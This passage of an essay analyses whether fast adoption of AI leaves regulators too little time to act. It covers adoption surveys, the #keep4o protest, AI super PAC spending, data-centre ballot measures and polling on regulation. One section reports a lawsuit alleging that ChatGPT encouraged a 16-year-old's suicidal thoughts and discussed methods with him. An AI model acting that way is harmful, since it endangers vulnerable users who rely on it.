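Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford's business school, argues that fast adoption is a reason to worry. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulating a new industry as "a race" between officials who are learning and an interest group that is growing. A government can impose the best rule on a mature technology before the industry is strong enough to resist it, but nobody yet knows the best rule for a new one. Laboratory tests show little about how a product will affect society, so regulators mostly learn by watching people use it. But use also makes the industry bigger, which gives it more political power. By the time regulators know the best rule, they may no longer be able to impose it.

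Other economists had already modelled how fast society should adopt a technology with uncertain harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because people discover the harms sooner. Callander accepts Gans's point about learning but asks whether the government will still have the power to act on what it learns.

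In Callander's account, that power depends on votes, which an industry can deliver in four ways. It can have many workers in its firms and supply chain, a message that the public likes, money, or supporters in the places that decide elections. These advantages tend to grow with an industry's sales, but not proportionally. Callander cites cryptocurrency as an alarming example, since its companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. But cryptocurrency had fairly few users, and the industry's power came from the high market value of a few firms, so it is an awkward example for an argument about adoption. An industry can have money well before it has many users, in which case slower adoption would not help regulators much.

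Regulators also start at a disadvantage, because the firms developing AI may know more about its dangers than anyone else and have little reason to share what they know if they hope to profit. In earlier work, Callander and Li found that competition makes this problem worse.

Callander adds that politics can lock in a technology's design as well as its legal treatment. The first companies in a market are usually the first to have lobbyists, and they can press for technical standards that suit their own products. A newcomer with a different design risks having the law turned against it, so it copies the leaders. Collingridge worried about the same rigidity but mostly blamed engineering and money. If Callander is right, a safer design could fail in the market simply because its makers entered late.

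### A worked example

Callander's argument doesn't quite establish that speed matters. If regulators' knowledge and the industry's power both depend only on the number of users, faster growth brings both forward without changing which comes first. Speed can change the outcome only if some part of the process doesn't speed up with adoption. Lawmaking is an obvious candidate, since hearings, drafting and elections don't happen sooner just because an app is growing quickly.

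Suppose officials recognise a product's harm when it has 10 million users, a law takes 24 months to pass, and the industry can block the law once the product has 50 million users. Growing from 10 million to 50 million users takes log₂(5), or about 2.32, doublings. Officials therefore have about 56 months to pass the law if the number of users doubles every two years, but only about 14 months, less than the 24 they need, if it doubles every six months.

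| Event | Users double every 24 months | Users double every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Officials recognise the harm (10 million users) | month 80 | month 20 |
| The law is ready to pass | month 104 | month 44 |
| The industry can block it (50 million users) | month 135 | month 34 |

The law passes with more than two years to spare if growth is slow, but ten months late if growth is fast. It passes just in time if the number of users doubles in a little over ten months, and any faster growth makes it late. Both products have 10 million users when officials start preparing the law, and by the time it passes the slow-growing one has 20 million and the fast-growing one has 160 million.

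The result depends heavily on the assumption that lawmakers take 24 months. If they could finish in 12, they would beat even the fast product by about two months. The time real legislatures take varies much more than that. Congress took seven years to respond to the first arguments about car design, but less than two months to pass the TikTok law. An agency that already has the power to make rules may not need a new law.

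The blocking point of 50 million is the most doubtful number in the example. Nobody has identified such a threshold in any of the cases so far, and TikTok's defeat in Congress, New York's second attempt to cap ride-hailing and the results of Uber's petitions are all evidence against one. An industry probably gains power as it grows, but it may gain that power gradually and may later lose it.

### When harm takes years to appear

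Learning about a technology's harms can also depend on how much time has passed. Asbestos cancers typically appear decades after exposure, so exposing more people in a given year would not have revealed the cancers that year.

Suppose the harm in the example becomes apparent 60 months after launch, however many users there are. The slow product then has fewer than 6 million users, and officials have about 75 months before the industry can stop them, three times as long as they need. The fast product passed 50 million users in month 34 and has about a billion by month 60. Even if the industry had no political power, the fast product would have exposed far more people to the harm before anyone noticed it.

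This version may overstate the time available to regulate the slow product. A rare disease can go unnoticed until many people have it, so officials may need both a large number of users and a long wait to recognise the harm. If they recognise it only 60 months after the product reaches 10 million users, they do so in month 140 for the slow product, but the industry could already block a law in month 135. To leave time to pass the law as well, the number of users would have to double no more often than about every three years. If the harm takes long enough to appear, even ordinary growth leaves too little time to regulate, as may have happened with leaded petrol.

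Research takes time too. Australia's regulator is following the same families for two years to find out how its social media age limit has affected them, and enrolling more children wouldn't reveal the two-year effects any sooner. Some harms from AI, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, should be quick to spot. Others, such as effects on how children learn to write, could take until those children grow up to measure.

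Speed therefore matters to the extent that learning about a technology's harms or making laws takes the same time however quickly people adopt it. It matters much less when a product's harm is obvious at once and an agency can act on it within months.

### Opponents multiply too

If a product does harm, wider use increases the number of people harmed as well as the number of defenders. The example so far has included only the growth in defenders, but the people harmed may also organise, as New York's taxi drivers did.

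Suppose the product injures one user in 100, and each injured person carries as much political weight as 100 satisfied users. That ratio is conceivable because, as Callander points out, politicians respond to people whose vote depends on an issue, and most satisfied users vote on other issues. If the injury is immediate, opponents and supporters are evenly matched however many people use the product, so faster growth never gives the industry a political advantage.

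A delay between use and injury changes this. If the injury takes 24 months to appear, today's victims were already using the product two years ago. When the number of users doubles every 24 months, there were half as many then, so the opposition has half the weight of the supporters. When it doubles every six months, there were only one-sixteenth as many. Fast growth gives the industry a temporary advantage because satisfied customers appear before victims do.

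The advantage is temporary because growth must eventually stop. Once everyone who wants the product has it, the victims catch up within two years. This is roughly what happened in New York, where Uber won easily in 2015 and lost badly in 2018. But a temporary advantage can have lasting effects if the industry uses it to get a law passed. Supplement makers did this in 1994 and cryptocurrency companies in 2025, and their opponents now need a majority to undo those laws. A fast-growing industry may hinder later regulation more by winning a favourable law early than by blocking unfavourable ones.

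Victims also have to know what hurt them and be able to act together, and children exposed to lead could never do either. On the other hand, satisfied users may be less loyal than the example assumes, because not everyone who uses AI would defend it. The Pew Research Center found that 49 per cent of American adults were using chatbots in 2026, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, but that only 16 per cent expected AI to benefit society, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

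### How fast AI is spreading

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though this lag varied widely between countries and technologies. The lag was shorter for newer technologies.

That average can't be compared directly with the figures people quote about AI, because Comin and Hobijn count from a technology's invention, while most AI comparisons start from the first product that ordinary people could use. For generative AI, that usually means ChatGPT, released in late 2022. Researchers built simple neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, in the 1950s, and AI's adoption doesn't look especially fast if counted from then.

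Measured that way, generative AI has spread very fast. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports survey results showing that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. It had spread faster at work than the personal computer, and faster overall than both the computer and the internet. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the internet took two years to reach 20 per cent of people and the personal computer took three. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, to which the same economists contribute, estimates that generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that computers took. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, though its comparison relies heavily on household electronics.

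Part of the explanation is that AI is easy to try. An office had to buy a personal computer, find room for it and teach someone to use it. A person who already has a phone or a laptop can try a chatbot in a minute. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that many of the tools cost little or nothing. The same percentage of users may therefore represent much less commitment to AI than it did to personal computers.

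Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, raised a similar objection in 2024, when an early version of the Bick, Blandin and Deming paper put use at about 40 per cent. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the paper a "hype case study" because its headline figure would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. In the same survey, only 24 per cent of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and it had assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Both descriptions were accurate, because the economists were mainly measuring how many people had started using generative AI and Narayanan was asking how much they used it.

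The newest figures have not settled this question. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that the share of working-age Americans who use generative AI rose by 10 percentage points in a year to 54.6 per cent. The share then rose by about 6 points to 60.8 per cent in August 2026. Growth slowed, as one would expect once most people have tried a technology.

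Frequent use may be growing much faster. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that Epoch AI, a research group, and the pollster Ipsos found that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. For the worked example, the Epoch figures would give AI a doubling time of about four months, while the past year's growth in any use would give more than six years. Neither rate can last, since even the slower one would eventually take use past 100 per cent.

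Other estimates of daily use differ a good deal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that 62 per cent of people were using generative AI in May 2026 and about a quarter of them used it every day, or roughly 15 per cent of all people. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) gives 30 per cent for November. The study, by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also found that 75 per cent of adults had tried generative AI. Some of the gap in daily use could be real growth over the six months, and some presumably comes from differences in the samples and questions.

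It is also unclear whether use at work is still rising. In the Harvard tracker, the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 40.7 per cent in November 2025 to 45.2 per cent in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*), then fell to 40.5 per cent in August. One low summer reading doesn't establish a decline, and the trade association put the share at 47 per cent in November. Stanford notes that a survey by Hartley and others also found a fall, while Gallup's found a continued rise.

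The answer also depends on whether firms or workers are asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, by the Census Bureau's count, while about 41 per cent of workers said they were using generative AI for their jobs. Most firms are small, so a count of firms gives little weight to the large employers where many people work. Some employees may also be using AI without their employer having decided to adopt it, and they can stop more easily than a company can undo a reorganisation.

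### Trying AI and depending on it

In the race between adoption and regulation, how intensively a technology is used may matter more than how widely. The two have diverged before. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived*, found that over two centuries poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

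The best evidence on how deeply workers have adopted AI comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones they did and which of those involved generative AI. More than 20 per cent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 per cent used it in only one out of six. The share using it for any single task never reached 70 per cent. Managers and people in business, finance and computing used it most, and people in personal services least.

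If fewer than half of the people doing a task use AI for it, the task can evidently still be done without AI. An employer facing a strict rule on AI could return to the old method, or copy others who never stopped using it. That will become harder if firms stop training people in the old method or stop hiring people who know it.

People who use AI may well use it for more tasks over time. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. This could be because learning to use AI takes some effort at first, a sunk investment in Coate and Morris's terms, and each new use after that takes little.

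The trade association tried to measure dependence directly. Wham reports that the typical worker who uses AI would want a raise of $2,800 to go without it for a year, and that the average was about $5,600. The average is twice the typical answer because a minority value AI far more than the rest do, and they are the most likely to fight a rule. But nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and the question has the same flaw as asking a student to quit TikTok while others stay on it, because a worker who stops using AI while colleagues continue will fall behind them. Some of the $2,800 may be compensation for falling behind, which workers wouldn't need if a rule applied to everyone.

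The association's estimate of time saved also looks high. Its respondents said AI saved them about six hours a week. The Harvard tracker's August figures imply about two hours for each worker who uses AI, assuming a 40-hour week. Workers would still notice losing two hours, but they would have a much weaker reason to complain to their senators.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect the deeper kind of adoption to be slow. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but its effects will appear only as fast as people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone reforms how trials work. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that transforming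 the economy would take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds.

If they are right, regulators have more time than the number of users suggests, at least before hospitals, banks and schools can't function without AI. Executives' forecasts also support this view. In a mid-2026 survey reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, executives expected only a net 4 per cent of firms to start using AI over the next three years, and in most countries they forecast a fall in the use of generative AI. Those forecasts deserve little weight, however, because near-daily use seems to have grown quickly in the same year.

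Slow organisational change doesn't help regulators in every respect. Harms that come from deep dependence, such as when hospital staff can no longer work without a faulty system, will also appear slowly, so regulators will take longer to learn about them. Nobody's work depended heavily on saccharin, but its users still stopped a ban within months. If many people like something and can't easily replace it, they may be able to defeat a rule that takes it away, even if they could manage without it.

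### How long rules have taken

A proper test of whether faster adoption leaves less time to regulate would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to how their regulation turned out. It would record how fast each one spread, when good evidence of harm appeared and when the first binding rule took effect. The diffusion research covers only how fast technologies spread. Comin and Hobijn measured when countries adopted technologies, not when they regulated them, and Callander's argument is theoretical, with no data.

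Leaded petrol had been on sale in the United States for about 51 years when the first federal limits arrived, and CFCs had existed for 50 years when the government banned most CFC sprays. Facebook was 18 years old when the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, and New York capped ride-hailing about five years after UberX began its rapid expansion. In these cases, the products that spread faster met serious rules sooner, but this crude comparison is weak evidence. The cases were hand-picked, traffic jams are easier to see than damage to the ozone layer, and governments in 1930 had far fewer regulatory agencies.

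Splitting each delay into the years before and after good evidence of harm is more informative. With CFC sprays, 46 years passed before Molina and Rowland published their warning, and the ban followed four years later. With lead, the federal limits came nine years after Patterson challenged Kehoe, though Henderson had raised the alarm forty years before Patterson did. In these two cases, ignorance of the harm delayed regulation for much longer than open political resistance did, although the lead industry helped to prolong the ignorance. Faster adoption of CFC sprays would not have shortened the 46 years by much, because nobody had thought to ask where the gas went, but it would have put more gas in the air by the time somebody did.

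## Who now depends on AI and who opposes it

About three in five working-age Americans use generative AI, and 31 per cent of employed adults say their job requires it, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey from the summer of 2026. This may give many people a reason to defend AI, but they have so far done much less than saccharin's users, who wrote to Congress, or Uber's customers, who swamped officials with email. A few of AI's investors have been far more active politically.

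### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The closest AI has come to the saccharin revolt was a user protest against a company, OpenAI, with no regulator involved. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model, but users objected so strongly that the company brought it back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision despite a bigger protest.

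Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The count excludes replies, reposts and complaints made elsewhere, so there were more protesters than this, but they were still a small and very committed group.

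Their reasons resemble those of saccharin's users more than those of a firm with money sunk in equipment. Wu used a language model to sort the posts, and about 23,000 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31 per cent praised how the model talked, and 28 per cent said nothing else could replace it. Only 11 per cent cited its help with particular tasks or the user's history with it. A post could count towards two reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) gives more weight to work. It found that some users had built the model into their routines and saw its removal as a loss of productivity. It also concludes that people protested largely because OpenAI had given them no choice.

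Some of the protesters were resisting safety measures. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked, and protesters objected to this too. Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that users' emotional attachment to a model shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change it. Naito analysed 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of those in Japanese and 38 per cent of those in English.

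People who post about losing a model are not typical of its users, however, and later events went against Naito's argument, since the protest only delayed the change by about six months. It was also mainly a dispute between customers and their supplier. A legislature that took away a model people loved might face a stronger backlash than OpenAI did, because its members have to face elections.

### Business customers, lenders and governments

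Businesses that use AI have begun to lobby over its regulation, though it is unclear how much their dependence on AI motivates them. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, which put duties on the companies that use the software as well as those that make it. Business groups joined technology companies in asking for changes, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law by five months. A business could oppose such a law simply because it expects paperwork, even if it doesn't depend on AI.

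General Motors and JPMorganChase, both large customers of AI companies, helped sponsor a Washington gala in June 2026 alongside Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Sponsoring a gala is a minor political act and provides little evidence of which rules these companies would oppose.

Companies borrow heavily to build data centres, so lenders have a stake in how AI is regulated. A rule that reduced demand for AI would make their loans riskier. But a ban on new data centres could benefit banks that have lent against finished ones by making those buildings more valuable, just as strict standards for new power plants made old plants more valuable.

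Governments can be customers, promoters and regulators of AI at once. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. President Trump has pushed for a federal framework that would override "cumbersome" state laws (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, have argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

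In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even when warned that China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

The federal government's resistance to strict AI rules is hard to attribute to adoption. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Americans used more AI in 2025 than in 2023, but the policy changed because a new president took office. A government that sees AI as a contest with China would probably resist strict rules even if hardly anyone used chatbots.

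### Leading the Future and Public First

Following the cryptocurrency industry's example, AI investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

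The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit connected with the network on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

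AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, and much of that money came from the side that wants more regulation. AI companies are split over regulation, as companies were over leaded petrol. Anthropic's critics can point out, however, that a company may favour rules because they would burden its rivals more.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By either count, the race accounted for more than 40 per cent of the $50.7 million the networks spent on primaries.

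Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money therefore helped at most to replace one supporter of AI rules with another, which weakens the result as a warning to other legislators. Public First lost despite outspending its opponents by nearly two to one. Politicians considering an AI bill can now expect a well-funded attack, but also well-funded help, which Sherrod Brown did not have against the cryptocurrency industry in 2024.

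The networks were much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

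Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". According to White, AI super PACs, like the cryptocurrency ones, won every race that their candidates were sure to win, but most of their money in close races backed losers. The industry's side has been more positive in public, but even before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

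The results also don't support Public First's convenient reading that voters were choosing between two approaches to AI safety. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First's own Republican arm. In a bad year for Republicans, those candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The results do suggest that $100 million is not enough to make siding with the AI industry politically safe.

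This money also did not depend much on AI's users. Leading the Future got it from a few people who had grown rich from technology companies or expected to. Their wealth reflects what investors think AI will earn, so the group could have run much the same campaign with a tenth as many people using chatbots.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026 and voted against the data centres in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more banned all data centres, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Voters also decided against data centres in all seven Illinois measures. Both states already have more than 200 data centres operating, so the industry's presence had not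 won it enough local support. In an October poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more.

Data centers were also an issue in statewide races. Sherrod Brown, who won back his Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the races for senator and governor in Texas had both campaigned against the industry's privileges. James Talarico, the new senator, wanted to end a state sales tax exemption whose cost was approaching a projected $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the new governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc,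 2026).

This opposition grew quickly. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that in December 2025, 36 per cent of American voters favoured having a data centre nearby, 32 per cent opposed it and the rest were unsure. A separate survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that opposition rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, and opposition rose just as much among those who answered twice, so the increase came from people changing their minds.

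Wider use of AI led to this opposition indirectly. Companies built more data centres to meet actual or expected demand for AI, and the neighbours opposed them. Voters were motivated by electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. None of these motives relates to what an AI model might do. A company could satisfy many of the neighbours by paying for its own power plant, and they would then have no particular reason to care whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

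The Washington AI Network's survey supports this suspicion. Respondents at first opposed a local data centre by 47 per cent to 34. After hearing about a package that included lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs and money for schools, they supported one by 50 per cent to 24. The package was hypothetical, which made it easier to support, and the network has ties to the industry. But people who oppose a data centre because of its costs may well accept it if somebody else bears them.

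The measures are also a selective sample, since opponents presumably put them on the ballot where they expected to win. Most of them restrict new construction without affecting what is already built, and a company that loses in one town can often build in another.

### Parents, attorneys general and workers

Some parents object to the product itself. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. He had used GPT-4o, the model that other users were campaigning to keep that month.

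The companies made changes before any court had found them liable. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the following month senators introduced the bill to ban AI companions for minors. As in Australia, the users who would lose access are too young to vote, but their parents can.

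State attorneys general have since sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. Attorneys general can pay for long cases and demand documents, which few parents could do alone. Most are also elected, so they presumably expect voters to approve of the lawsuits.

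The parents' lawsuits are the clearest case of the spread of AI creating opponents who want safety rules. Unlike the harm from lead, this harm appeared quickly enough for families to connect it with the product.

Workers are a much larger group, but a less united one. In Annenberg's survey 58 per cent of adults expected AI to be bad for jobs, but only 29 per cent were worried about their own job or hours. Unions have won some protection by bargaining. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and got limits on studios' use of AI. Unions have had mixed results with legislation. In 2025 California's main union federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire people. Both houses passed it over the opposition of business groups, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

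Workers may also find it hard to say which rule they want. A union can bargain over the jobs its members already have, but people a firm never hires because of AI have no union to represent them. Testing models for dangerous abilities would not help either group.

### Do heavy users want fewer rules?

In American polls, most people want AI regulated. Rutgers found that 59 per cent wanted strict regulation, including majorities of both parties, while 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that nearly eight in ten voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to act. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that likely voters preferred required safeguards to the alternative in each of six questions.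 Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) checked respondents against voter files and found that people who vote want regulation more than people who don't.

Other countries show a similar pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in their aims, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference held in every country except China, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

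None of this tests the claim directly, because overall support could be high while the heaviest users were turning against regulation. The best comparison is in the Annenberg survey, which drew its sample at random and divided people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once to a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The results for June and July 2026 were:

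| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Expects AI's impact on the country to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |

Heavy users are much more optimistic about AI than non-users, but nearly two-thirds of them still want more regulation. The eight-point gap between them and non-users on this question could be chance, though a similar gap in the spring suggests it is real. But heavy users who don't want more regulation mostly think the current amount is about right. They are less likely than non-users to say the government has gone too far, the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use turned people against regulation.

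The 18 per cent of Americans who use AI several times a day hold very different views, according to the Washington AI Network's survey. Two-thirds of them would support a local data centre. On AI regulation, they would trust the judgment of the head of an AI company over that of their member of Congress by 44 per cent to 34, while the public as a whole preferred Congress by 34 to 26. This is the best evidence that dependence on AI creates allies for the industry.

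However, heavy users were as likely as the general public to choose Congress. Heavy users were more willing to trust an AI executive mainly because fewer of them were unsure. People can also trust an executive's judgment and still want rules, particularly when some AI executives are asking for them.

The results on data centres are harder to reconcile. Annenberg found only 17 per cent of heavy users in favour of a local one, a few weeks after the other survey found two-thirds. Annenberg's heavy users are a broader group. They make up about 34 per cent of adults, and a little under half of them used AI almost every day. But even if all the supporters were near-daily users, only about 36 per cent of near-daily users would be in favour. Differences in wording and recruitment must explain much of the remaining gap. Annenberg's survey is the more reliable of the two because it used a random sample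 and published its tables.

Other surveys found results closer to Annenberg's. Russell and colleagues found that both users and non-users wanted more regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50 per cent of all adults. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, although knowing about AI is different from using it.

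All these comparisons probably exaggerate how much using AI changes people's minds, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. Young people are a partial exception. They use AI more than older people do, but Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought it did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. That was the largest increase in any age group. Many young people may use AI because their classmates and colleagues do, much as students stay on TikTok.

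### Two readings of the backlash

This evidence can be read as showing that adoption doesn't prevent regulation and may even encourage it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' use of AI had been rising while their opinion of it had been getting worse. The neighbours and parents organised after AI had spread, and partly because of its spread. The AI industry's money met more resistance than the cryptocurrency industry's had two years earlier. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people defend a product just because they use it. But a backlash may not lead to legislation. The public has been angry about social media for years without Congress doing much.

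The other reading of the polls is that people don't yet depend on AI enough to defend it. Only about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and most workers could still do their jobs without one. If so, Americans are in the position of Cincinnati's residents when they signed the petition for speed governors, before the opposing campaign had begun.

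On a rough estimate from Annenberg's figures, the share of Americans who want more regulation would fall only from 68 to 63 per cent if everyone came to share the heavy users' present views. Heavy users' own support for more regulation rose from 60 to 63 per cent between the two surveys, though the group's membership had changed and the difference could be chance. So there is little sign yet that dependence is turning the third of adults who use AI most against regulation. But someone who has used a chatbot many times in a month may still be able to give it up easily, and no survey here isolates the people who could not.

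The polls also mostly ask about regulation in general, rather than about rules that would take away a product people use. Most people who drank diet cola in 1977 would presumably have said they wanted safe food, but they still protested when the FDA tried to ban saccharin. The GPT-4o protests show that at least some AI users would react the same way to losing a specific model. The first reading is much better supported for rules that leave the product available, such as testing requirements, than for rules that would remove a model people like.

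So far, AI users have been able to oppose data centres and still have cheap, fast chatbots. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of US adults used AI at least once a month and 62 per cent opposed building more data centres in the country, so at least a third must have done both. If a shortage of computing power made chatbots expensive or slow, many of these people would have to choose between their chatbot and their opposition to data centres.

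## Whether early rules matter more for AI

Most Americans want AI regulated, and few seem to depend on it enough yet to fight a rule that would take it away. That may change, which is one reason to legislate soon. Two other reasons would hold even if users never became more dependent on AI. Some harms, like the damage lead did to children, are permanent, so a later law can't help the people already hurt. And a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can't take them back, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model.

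Early laws would matter even more if laws tend to last. A mistake made in 2026 would matter little by 2030 if legislatures regularly revised their decisions, but if they rarely do, the side that wins the first vote may keep its victory for decades. That makes a good early law more valuable and a bad one more harmful.

### How long a narrow victory lasts

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, studied more than 800 policies that voters in American states narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Approval made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

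Persistence is hard to measure because a popular policy is likely both to pass and to survive. Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Bad weather or a different race on the same ballot could have changed the result of a vote that close, so the policies that barely passed should otherwise resemble those that barely failed. If the two groups differ decades later, the vote is the likely cause.

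After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Losing the first vote therefore hurt a policy's long-term chances but was far from ruling it out. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades.

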